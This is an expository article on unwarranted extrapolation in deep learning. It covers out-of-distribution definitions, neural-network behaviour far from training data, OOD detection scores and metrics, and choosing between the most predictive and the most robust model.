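# Detecting unwarranted extrapolation in deep learning, and choosing between the most predictive and the most robust model

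## What is extrapolation, and when is it unwarranted?

In statistics and machine learning, extrapolation is prediction at inputs that the training data do not cover. A deep learning model is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. For instance, training on enough chest X-rays with their diagnoses can produce a function that labels a new X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The function returns an output for any input in the right format, even a photograph of a bicycle, and the output can look the same whether or not the training examples were relevant to that input. Much extrapolation is sound, but it is unwarranted when the training data and any assumptions the modeller has stated together leave several answers possible and the model returns a single definite one.

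This creates two practical problems. The first is detecting such predictions as they happen. The second is choosing which trained model to use when the one with the lowest error on familiar data is not the most robust to change.

### Distributions, domains and shifts

The usual set-up assumes that examples come from a training distribution *P*, a probability distribution over pairs of an input *X* and a label *Y*. For a skin-cancer classifier, *P* describes the photographs and diagnoses that one clinic would go on producing if nothing about it ever changed. Training looks for a function *f* with a low average loss on the examples (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), as a stand-in for the expected loss

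$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Developers then check *f* on held-out examples from the same *P*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this check as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from *P*. It does not extend to data from anywhere else.

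A domain is a source or setting that data come from, such as one hospital. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a 2018 study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out ones from the original. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. For example, a drug trial that enrols only adults has no infants in its support. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The label depends on the input's source, so an X-ray from a second hospital is OOD even if it looks just like the first hospital's.

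Distributions can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation of input to label stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, recount a field study in Thailand of a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The disease was the same in the clinics, but the model could not grade many of their retinal photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the training classes. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022), in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that receives something that is neither. Every label the classifier can assign is then wrong, so *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction.

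A spurious feature predicts the label in training through a relation that can change or reverse elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helps predict cancer in the archived images, but not in a clinic where the classifier sees the lesion before any doctor has marked it.

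### Outside the convex hull

"Not covered by the training data" has at least three meanings in the literature, and they classify ordinary cases differently. The geometric meaning uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For inputs that are single numbers, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction is extrapolation if its input lies outside the hull, and interpolation otherwise.

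*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) adopts this definition and shows that it puts nearly every new input outside the hull when the data have many dimensions. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in some direction, and adding dimensions adds directions in which it can be extreme. The paper relies on a theorem about points spread uniformly in a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of *N* earlier ones goes to 1 if *N* exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if *N* falls short of it. The result holds only in the limit, but as a rough guide, the threshold at *d* = 100 is about 11 trillion examples, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

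Real data behave much the same way. The three researchers took the internal features that an image network computes for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and counted how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% did, but only 26% did with twenty and 1% with thirty. They conclude that deployed models extrapolate practically all the time, and that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model generalises.

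Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. If the existing data are points on a circle, a new point on the circle lies outside the polygon they form, but it still lies between two of them when position is measured along the circle. Images may likewise occupy a thin curved sheet (a "manifold") within the space of all possible pixel values. Bonnasse-Gahot tested this on small image classifiers by training an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them, on the activity of each classifier's last hidden layer. Eight coordinates, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates the great majority of test images lay inside the hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026)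 judges that both accounts are probably right, which seems fair because the dispute is mostly about which coordinates to draw the hull in.

The hull test can also miss extrapolation. If the training data form a ring, points in the empty middle count as interpolation because they lie inside the hull. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of mixtures of environmental exposures, warns that regions inside the hull may hold little or no data.

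### Where the data are thin

A natural fix is to count the training examples nearby. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes interpolation as prediction where the training distribution has a sufficiently high density, and extrapolation as prediction where the density is too low. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, use the strictest version of this definition. They set the density threshold at zero, so that extrapolation means prediction outside the support of the training distribution.

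There is some evidence that closeness to the training data matters more than being inside the hull. In a version of the autoencoder experiment with sixteen coordinates, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two criteria directly. Distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor of whether the classifier got an image right, while hull membership was unreliable. The result supports the density view but does not prove it, because the networks were small, the datasets were simple, and some of the distance measures did not fit this pattern for one weak classifier.

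Density also explains why so many OOD inputs are easy. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by withholding a group of materials from training, such as every compound containing a given element, and then predicting that group's properties. All of these tests are OOD by the usual definition. Yet when the team left out one element at a time, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the elements (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average). Even XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, did so on 68%. Chlorine was among the easy elements. The models describe atoms by general attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element can closely resemble elements in the training data.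 Most tasks had test data in regions that the training data covered well. The tasks with poor scores, which included hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, had test data mainly outside those regions.

Still, thin data are not always a problem. Someone who knows that a relation is a straight line can measure it at a few points and predict far beyond them. Distinguishing such a prediction from a model's guess requires examining the answer as well as the location of the input.

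### Where the data leave the answer open

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call a prediction an extrapolation when it is underdetermined, meaning that many different predictions fit the training data and the learning set-up equally well. Consider all the functions that satisfy the stated assumptions and whose error on the training distribution is close to the best achievable. If their predictions at an input *x* nearly coincide, the data determine the answer, but if they differ by more than the user can tolerate, a definite answer at *x* is unwarranted. Researchers can estimate the spread of these predictions by measuring how much separately trained models disagree.

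A toy problem from the same paper shows how the definitions differ. The training data are noisy points from the curve *y* = sin 4*x*, with *x* only between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. The point *x* = 0.5 is inside the hull but in a gap with no data, while *x* = 3 is outside the hull and also in a region with no data. A flexible neural network can fit the training data and still predict almost anything at either point. If the modeller knows that the curve is a sine wave and lacks only its height and frequency, the data determine both well, and the prediction at *x* = 3 becomes reasonable. Only the assumptions have changed, and neither the hull nor the density depends on them.

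Pfister and Bühlmann make the same point formally. Outside the support, the expected label is not a function of the training distribution, because two processes can produce identical training data and still have different expected labels there. Predicting it therefore requires extra assumptions. Some fix the form of the relation, as with the sine wave. Others restrict its behaviour, for example by requiring it to be periodic or always increasing, and others rely on a known mechanism. An experimenter who measures gravity in a laboratory can work out the energy needed to launch a rocket, because the physical mechanism is known. A drug trial in adults does not support a similar inference about infants, because nobody fully understands how the drug's effect depends on age.

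Assumptions may also narrow the range of possible values without determining a single one. Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that a function's slope outside the data stays within the range of its slopes inside them. Suppose a curve has the value 10 at the edge of the data, and its slope within the data ranges from 1 to 3. Two units further out, its value must then lie between 12 and 16. The assumption warrants predicting that interval, but not 14 alone. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives related guarantees for neural networks, with explicit error rates in a region beyond the training data that varies in size with the smoothness of the target function. All such guarantees depend on an assumption about the function's behavior where there are no data to check it.

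### The coffee robot

In Plaut's example, the training data lack information about values. A robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients throughout training. When deployed, it encounters a vase. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

More training on vase-free data cannot help. Suppose three scoring rules agree on every surface without a vase, but one penalises breaking a vase, one rewards it and one ignores it. All three give every training episode the same score. A larger network or ten times as many vase-free episodes would leave them tied, because their difference never affects the training loss. Most people would say the vase should survive, but they know this from outside the training data, and a designer who wrote it in would be adding an assumption. Including vases in the training data would also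 break the tie, as Plaut grants, but designers cannot list every object in advance, and some objects do not exist yet when training ends.

The vase looks new, but an input can be ambiguous even when it looks familiar. In CoinRun, a video game that Plaut also discusses, a software agent trained on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. By the end of training, it collected the coin in about 95% of attempts. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Only the position of one small object had changed, but the correct goal was undetermined because "get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels equally well. Ambiguity is therefore a different property from unfamiliarity. The chlorine compounds, for example, were unfamiliar by label but predictable in practice.

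An unwarranted extrapolation can happen to be correct, and a model can be wrong on ordinary inputs because they are noisy or hard. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that developers should judge a safety monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions. The paper found that very good scores at detecting out-of-distribution inputs can give a false impression of safety.

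### The most predictive and the most robust model

Suppose a developer has several trained candidates. The most predictive model is the one with the lowest expected error on data like the training data, that is, the lowest *R_P*(*f*). The most robust model is the one with the lowest worst-case error over a stated set 𝒬 of distributions:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f).$$

Some methods build this maximum into training itself; here it serves only to compare finished models.

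Everything depends on 𝒬. Take two skin-lesion classifiers with invented error rates, one that uses the surgical ink and one that ignores it.

| Model | Archive photographs | No ink | No ink, poor light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ink | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Ignores ink | 9% | 11% | 40% |

Which model is most robust depends on what 𝒬 contains. If 𝒬 contains only the archive, the most robust model is also the most predictive one, which uses ink. If 𝒬 also includes photographs without ink, the other model is more robust, with a worst-case error of 11% against 30%. If poor light is added as well, the model that uses ink is again more robust, at 35% against 40%. Requiring robustness to every distribution doesn't help, because any fixed classifier gets every answer wrong on some distribution, so all the candidates tie at 100%. Freiesleben and Grote reach the same view from the philosophy of science.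 On their account, robustness is always the stability of some target (say, the error rate) under changes to something else (say, the lighting), within a specified range of changes and up to a specified tolerance. A claim that a model "is robust" cannot be tested unless it specifies all of these.

Detecting extrapolation helps in choosing between the most predictive and the most robust model, because held-out error estimates how well a model will do on data like its training data. When inputs stay within what the training data cover, the most predictive model is the obvious choice. Beyond that, models with nearly identical held-out error can behave very differently. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, sometimes between models that differed only in the random seed used for training.

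In the materials tests, the ranking of models depended on which data was withheld from training. On ordinary held-out data from one large database, ALIGNN had the smallest average error of five models, 0.033 electronvolts per atom, and a random forest (an average over many decision trees) had the largest, 0.090. When Li and colleagues withheld a type of crystal symmetry, which mostly left similar structures in the training data, the ranking hardly changed. When they withheld hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the random forest came first or second. These are only a few elements, and some scores on them were worse than always guessing the average would have given, so even the top-ranked model may have been inaccurate. An extrapolation warning on a hydrogen compound is a reason to reconsider which model to use, and possibly to use none of them.

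A missing warning is weaker evidence. If doctors marked most of the cancers in the archive, nearly all of its many unmarked photographs show harmless lesions. An unmarked cancer then looks like a familiar input with a well-supported answer, "harmless", so a detector that searches for novelty is unlikely to flag it. This is also the case on which the two classifiers in the table would disagree.

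## What do neural networks predict far from their training data?

When the training data leave an answer open, a network's architecture and training determine what it predicts. Many classifiers provably become almost certain of some class as an input moves far enough from the training data, but in experiments, predictions on unfamiliar inputs drifted towards a cautious average. These two well-known findings can both be true of the same network, because the proof concerns inputs that keep growing in magnitude, while the experiments mostly used inputs of ordinary magnitude with strange content.

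### Confidence along a ray

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the model's confidence. Many networks compute their logits using weighted sums and the ReLU function, max(0, *t*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Both operations are piecewise linear, so the logits are too. The network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

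Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *a*, so that *ax* moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. There are finitely many of them, so the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there. From that point on, every logit changes linearly with *a*. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the leading class pulls away from the others without limit, and

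$$\lim_{a\to\infty}\ \max_k\ \frac{e^{f_k(ax)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(ax)}} = 1,$$

where *f_k* is the logit of class *k*. The theorem holds for almost every *x*, provided that no region gives two classes exactly the same slopes.

Suppose there are two classes whose logits differ by 0.5*a*. Confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5*a*)), which is 0.62 at *a* = 1, 0.92 at *a* = 5 and 0.99 at *a* = 10. It rises without any new evidence for the class. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only slows this rise. If the constant is 2, confidence reaches 0.99 at *a* = 20 instead.

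Classifiers can become overconfident even a short distance from their training data. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until ordinarily trained classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also proved, however, that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

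Several popular measures of uncertainty do not keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà proved this in *Know Your Limits* (2021) by scaling a single feature, which could be one laboratory value in a patient's record. As the feature grows, four measures settle at fixed values: the highest softmax probability, the entropy of the predicted distribution, the variance between several networks' predictions, and mutual information, which aims to isolate the uncertainty due to the model. The result covers ensembles (several separately trained networks) and Monte Carlo dropout (repeated runs of one network with random units switched off).

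The uncertainty can settle at a high value or a low one, and moving further out then doesn't change it. If five networks each become certain, three of one class and two of another, their average settles at 60% to 40% and remains uncertain. If all five choose the same class, the uncertainty falls to zero. The theorem assumes that every logit keeps responding to the scaled feature, which fails where a boundary between classes runs parallel to that feature's axis. In a two-dimensional example, an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had smaller flat regions.

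Whether predictions grow without limit also depends on the architecture. Layer normalisation rescales the activity within a layer to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which discards most of the information about how large the input was. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output of these networks (over random starting weights) grow without bound. A single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for any training set.

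Ziomek and colleagues' experiments with ordinary small networks agreed with the theory. Plain networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. When the team trained networks on smaller proteins and predicted a structural property of larger ones, normalisation raised R² from 0.31 to 0.50, although the networks were almost equal on familiar sizes. But levelling off is wrong if the true relation is a straight line, as they acknowledge. It also doesn't prevent high confidence in a classifier, since a logit gap that levels off at 5 still gives a confidence of 0.99.

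### Drift towards the best blind guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something close to the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions became more alike and moved towards what the paper calls the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

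$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f, y_i),$$

where *y_i* is the label of the *i*-th of *N* training examples. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. For squared error, it is the average label. Some regression models predict a mean and a spread and train with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, and for them it is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

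The researchers tested all three losses on eight datasets. The shifts included noise and blur, sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in training, new subtypes of familiar classes, skin images from another country, and product reviews by new customers. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs, and recorded the average probability with which it correctly identified test inputs. This number is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly separable. Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant when it was higher. In the regression models, the predicted spread increased with the shift, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

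The measure has limits, some of which the paper points out. A test set containing only one kind of training image would score as a large shift, although the network may handle it well. The product review test included only new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so part of the drift in that test may come from this selection.

The optimal constant is not always cautious. With ten equally common classes, it gives each a probability of 10%, which is plainly a guess. But if 95% of the lesions in a training set are harmless, a classifier that drifts all the way to the constant will call an unfamiliar lesion harmless with 95% confidence. A model trained with squared error to estimate age drifts towards the average age in its training data, and that number looks just like a real estimate. Developers can choose the loss so that the constant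 amounts to abstaining, but ordinary training does not do this.

### Why the predictions drift

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds bias terms, which are learned numbers that do not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that trained weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, the ones that training inputs use. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication yields a smaller result. The features shrink further at each layer until the bias terms dominate the output. When the researchers replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, the remaining layers output nearly the optimal constant, the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data.

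For example, suppose 80% of the training examples belong to class A and 20% to class B, and the bias terms alone favour A by a logit gap of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% probability of A. On familiar inputs, the features add 6 to this gap or subtract 6 from it, so the probability of A is above 99% or about 1%. If the features of an unfamiliar input have a tenth of that effect, they add or subtract 0.6, and the probability of A is 88% or 69%, fairly close to 80% in both cases.

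The team observed the shrinkage in small networks and in a larger one trained on ImageNet, with and without normalisation layers. They also found two exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to increase the loss as much as possible, produced larger features in a digit classifier and pushed its predictions further from the constant. A model that estimates age from photographs of faces followed the pattern under blur but not under impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

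Features don't always shrink on OOD inputs either. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet models and disputed the claim that OOD inputs typically have smaller features than ID ones. In several models, feature size varied widely even between familiar classes. Images with very little variation, such as a single block of colour, did often produce small features. These findings weaken the shrinking-feature explanation but don't quite refute it, because Müller and Hein measured the features before the final layer's weights act on them. A large feature vector can still have little effect if it points in a direction those weights ignore.

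### How both can be true

Hein and colleagues' own measurements contain both patterns. The table gives the average confidence of their ordinarily trained image classifiers.

| Training data | Own test images | Other image datasets | Random noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
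| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Confidence fell on every unrelated dataset and on plain noise, as the drift account predicts. But it still averaged 0.74 to 0.80, far above the 0.10 that the optimal constant for CIFAR-10 gives each class. A small, deliberate change to the noise then raised confidence to its maximum.

The logit gap along a ray helps reconcile the two accounts. Far enough out, the gap is roughly a slope times *a*. Feature shrinkage makes the slope small in unfamiliar directions, but the theorem requires only a nonzero slope. If the slope is 0.05 instead of 0.5, confidence is only 0.62 at *a* = 10 but still reaches 0.99 at *a* = 100. Kang and colleagues' proof of shrinkage, for a simplified ReLU network, limits inputs to a length of at most one. That network has no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output.

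The growth account therefore fits numerical inputs that can go well beyond their recorded range, such as a sensor reading or a body weight entered in grams instead of kilograms. Drift fits blurred photographs, sketches and other changes of content that leave the input's size about the same. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range, but that range gives only partial protection. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise back to valid pixel values, more than 98% of the resulting images still received over 95% confidence.

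Some shifts fit neither account. When an input strongly activates a learned feature, such as a wrinkle-like texture or the surgical ink around a skin lesion, there is no reason to expect the network's output to revert to its biases. Confidence can then stay high at ordinary input sizes, even though the feature no longer indicates what it did in training.

### Larger and more recent models

The ray argument does not apply directly to language models. A prompt is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot be multiplied by *a*. Most large models also normalise their layers and use smoother activation functions than ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their theorem extends to GELU, a common smooth activation function.

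In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. They measured each question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model had done on it before fine-tuning. In one version, the correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. The best constant prediction for the whole training set would also have given some probability to A and D. A fine-tuned model's blind guess therefore seems to come from the examples that were unfamiliar to it in training, which are a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the data.

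The internal mechanism looks less uniform in these models, where unfamiliar inputs can evidently enlarge internal representations as well as shrink them. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to continue straight lines from a few example points. Lines with larger coefficients than those in training increased the distances between its internal representations, and the increase grew through the layers. When they trained on the larger coefficients and tested on the smaller ones, the distances were too short instead. In a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics, removing some layers reduced the distances for general exam questions towards those for mathematics problems and raised accuracy on the exam questions from 36.7% to 44.1%. These measurements do not test the drift itself, because the distances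 are not predictions.

A model pretrained on many tables can behave differently again. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) tested TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others, on inputs beyond the range of its examples. For a periodic relation, the researchers re-expressed the input as a position on a circle, so new points fell among the old ones, and TabPFN predicted them well. For a relation that becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales, supplying the logarithms did not help. TabPFN kept its predictions within the range of labels it had seen, and its error was about 85% with the logarithms and 80% without them. Linear regression on the same logarithms had a lower error.

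## How can a detector tell that a single input is unfamiliar?

Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when they are still far too confident, so a detector can use the difference in confidence to tell them apart. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal features for an input are from those for the training data, or how probable the input is under a separate model. Nearly all detectors compute one number, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and compare it with a threshold.

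### Score, threshold, flag

Here, a higher score means a less familiar input, though many papers use the opposite sign. The developer computes the score *s*(*x*) for held-out examples from the training distribution, chooses a threshold τ above most of these scores, and flags any later input with *s*(*x*) > τ. If the developer has 1,000 held-out photographs and tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate, τ is the 950th-lowest score. The procedure needs no OOD examples, which is useful because developers rarely know what those will look like.

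The threshold fixes only the false-alarm rate, and only while familiar inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The number of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches depends on the score. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations. Thirty were post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained network without changing it.

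A single score can't show what is unusual about an input. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) used detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers to score butterfly images, handwritten digits and altered photographs. The detectors separated these groups from ordinary CIFAR-10 images well, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily with one another. Combining measurements into one score inevitably loses some information. For example, a score that adds two measurements is 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). The team proved that for practically any single score, there are different shifts in the inputs that leave the score's distribution exactly as it was on the training data.

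### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's quality is its AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. If three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

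Another common measure, FPR@95, is the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The name is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", where the positives are ID inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. A detector with an FPR@95 of 5% correctly rejects 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of ID inputs.

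That would be an excellent result on most benchmarks, but most of the detector's flags could still be wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD. The detector catches 95 of these 100 inputs. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. In general, if a fraction π of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a fraction *d* of them, and its false-alarm rate is *a*, then the fraction of flags that are right is

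$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

If 10% of inputs were OOD, 68% of the same detector's flags would be right. If 1% were OOD, its false-alarm rate would have to be below 1% for at least half of its flags to be right. Developers usually do not know this share, π, in advance.

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 changes with π. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the fraction of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. In one test, a classifier had been trained on news stories about six subjects, and stories about two other subjects made up 4.5% of the test data. The AUROC was 0.92, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.56.

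### Softmax confidence and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is simply the classifier's confidence. Its OOD score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x),$$

where *p_k* is the predicted probability of class *k*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

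MSP works even when the confidences are badly wrong as probabilities, because a detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC was 0.90. Subtler changes were harder to detect. For a model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC on words from weblogs was only 0.61.

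Softmax also discards information. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Take two inputs with logits (8, 3) and (5, 0). The gap is 5 in both cases, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−5)) = 0.993 in both. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that retains the overall level:

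$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

where *f_k* is the logit of class *k*. The log-sum-exp is 8.007 for the first input and 5.007 for the second, so their energies are −8.007 and −5.007. A threshold of −6 would flag only the second. The researchers found a real pair much like this one. A CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally confident about one of its own test images (1.00) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

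Familiar inputs may have larger logits because unfamiliar inputs often have less effect on a network's later layers, as the drift experiments showed. Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because the loss falls as the correct class's logit rises. This argument is incomplete because raising every logit equally lowers the energy without changing the loss, so the loss alone does not determine the energy. Whether energy indicates familiarity therefore needs to be tested in a given network.

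In the main test, on six OOD image sets, the energy score reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and it fell on two of the sets. The energy score thus helped mostly near the threshold that FPR@95 uses, so the gain matters less to anyone who would choose a different threshold.

### Distance in feature space

Another approach compares an input's features with those of the training data. The features, written φ(*x*), are usually the activity of the network's last hidden layer. Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from the average features of each class and, unlike ordinary distance, accounts for some features varying more than others. When the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance is found by dividing each feature's squared difference from the mean by its variance, then adding the results. Suppose one feature has a variance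 of 4 and another has a variance of 0.25. A point two units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A point two units away along the second axis has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because familiar inputs almost never lie that far from the mean in that direction.

For a classifier, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

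Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class *c*, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around their class averages, including how they vary together. The method treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and gives all the clouds the same shape. A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data. It aims to improve detection of OOD inputs that closely resemble the training classes.

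Real features can violate these assumptions badly. Müller and Hein compared two accurate ImageNet models on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. With the Mahalanobis score, the model with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, while the model with 84.5% accuracy had 31.3%. In the more accurate model, the length of the feature vector varied far more than a shared bell shape would allow. Inputs with short vectors got low scores whether or not they were familiar, and many of the OOD images had short vectors. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ method rescales every feature vector to length one before fitting the clouds. It improved average detection consistently across the models they examined.

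Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the bell shape altogether. They also rescale feature vectors to length one, but their score is the distance from a new input's vector *z* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training examples:

$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

If the *k*-th neighbour is close, at least *k* training examples lie nearby, so a lower score roughly indicates a higher density of training examples. The team used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same statistic and sets its threshold with the sorting procedure described earlier.

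Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can give different results for the same input. Suppose a class has a single feature, with a value of −3 for half of its training examples and +3 for the other half, perhaps because the class "bird" contains birds in flight and birds on branches. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9. A new input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, which marks it as familiar as an input can be, even though its nearest neighbour in the training data is 3 units away.

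Sun and colleagues compared the scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives FPR@95 on two of their five OOD sets and the average over all five.

| Score | House numbers | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Nearest-neighbour distance had the best average but did not come first on either set shown. Mahalanobis distance was by far the best detector of house numbers but almost useless on scenes. A ranking by averages hides such large differences, which matter a great deal when most of the unfamiliar inputs are of one kind.

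### Density and reconstruction

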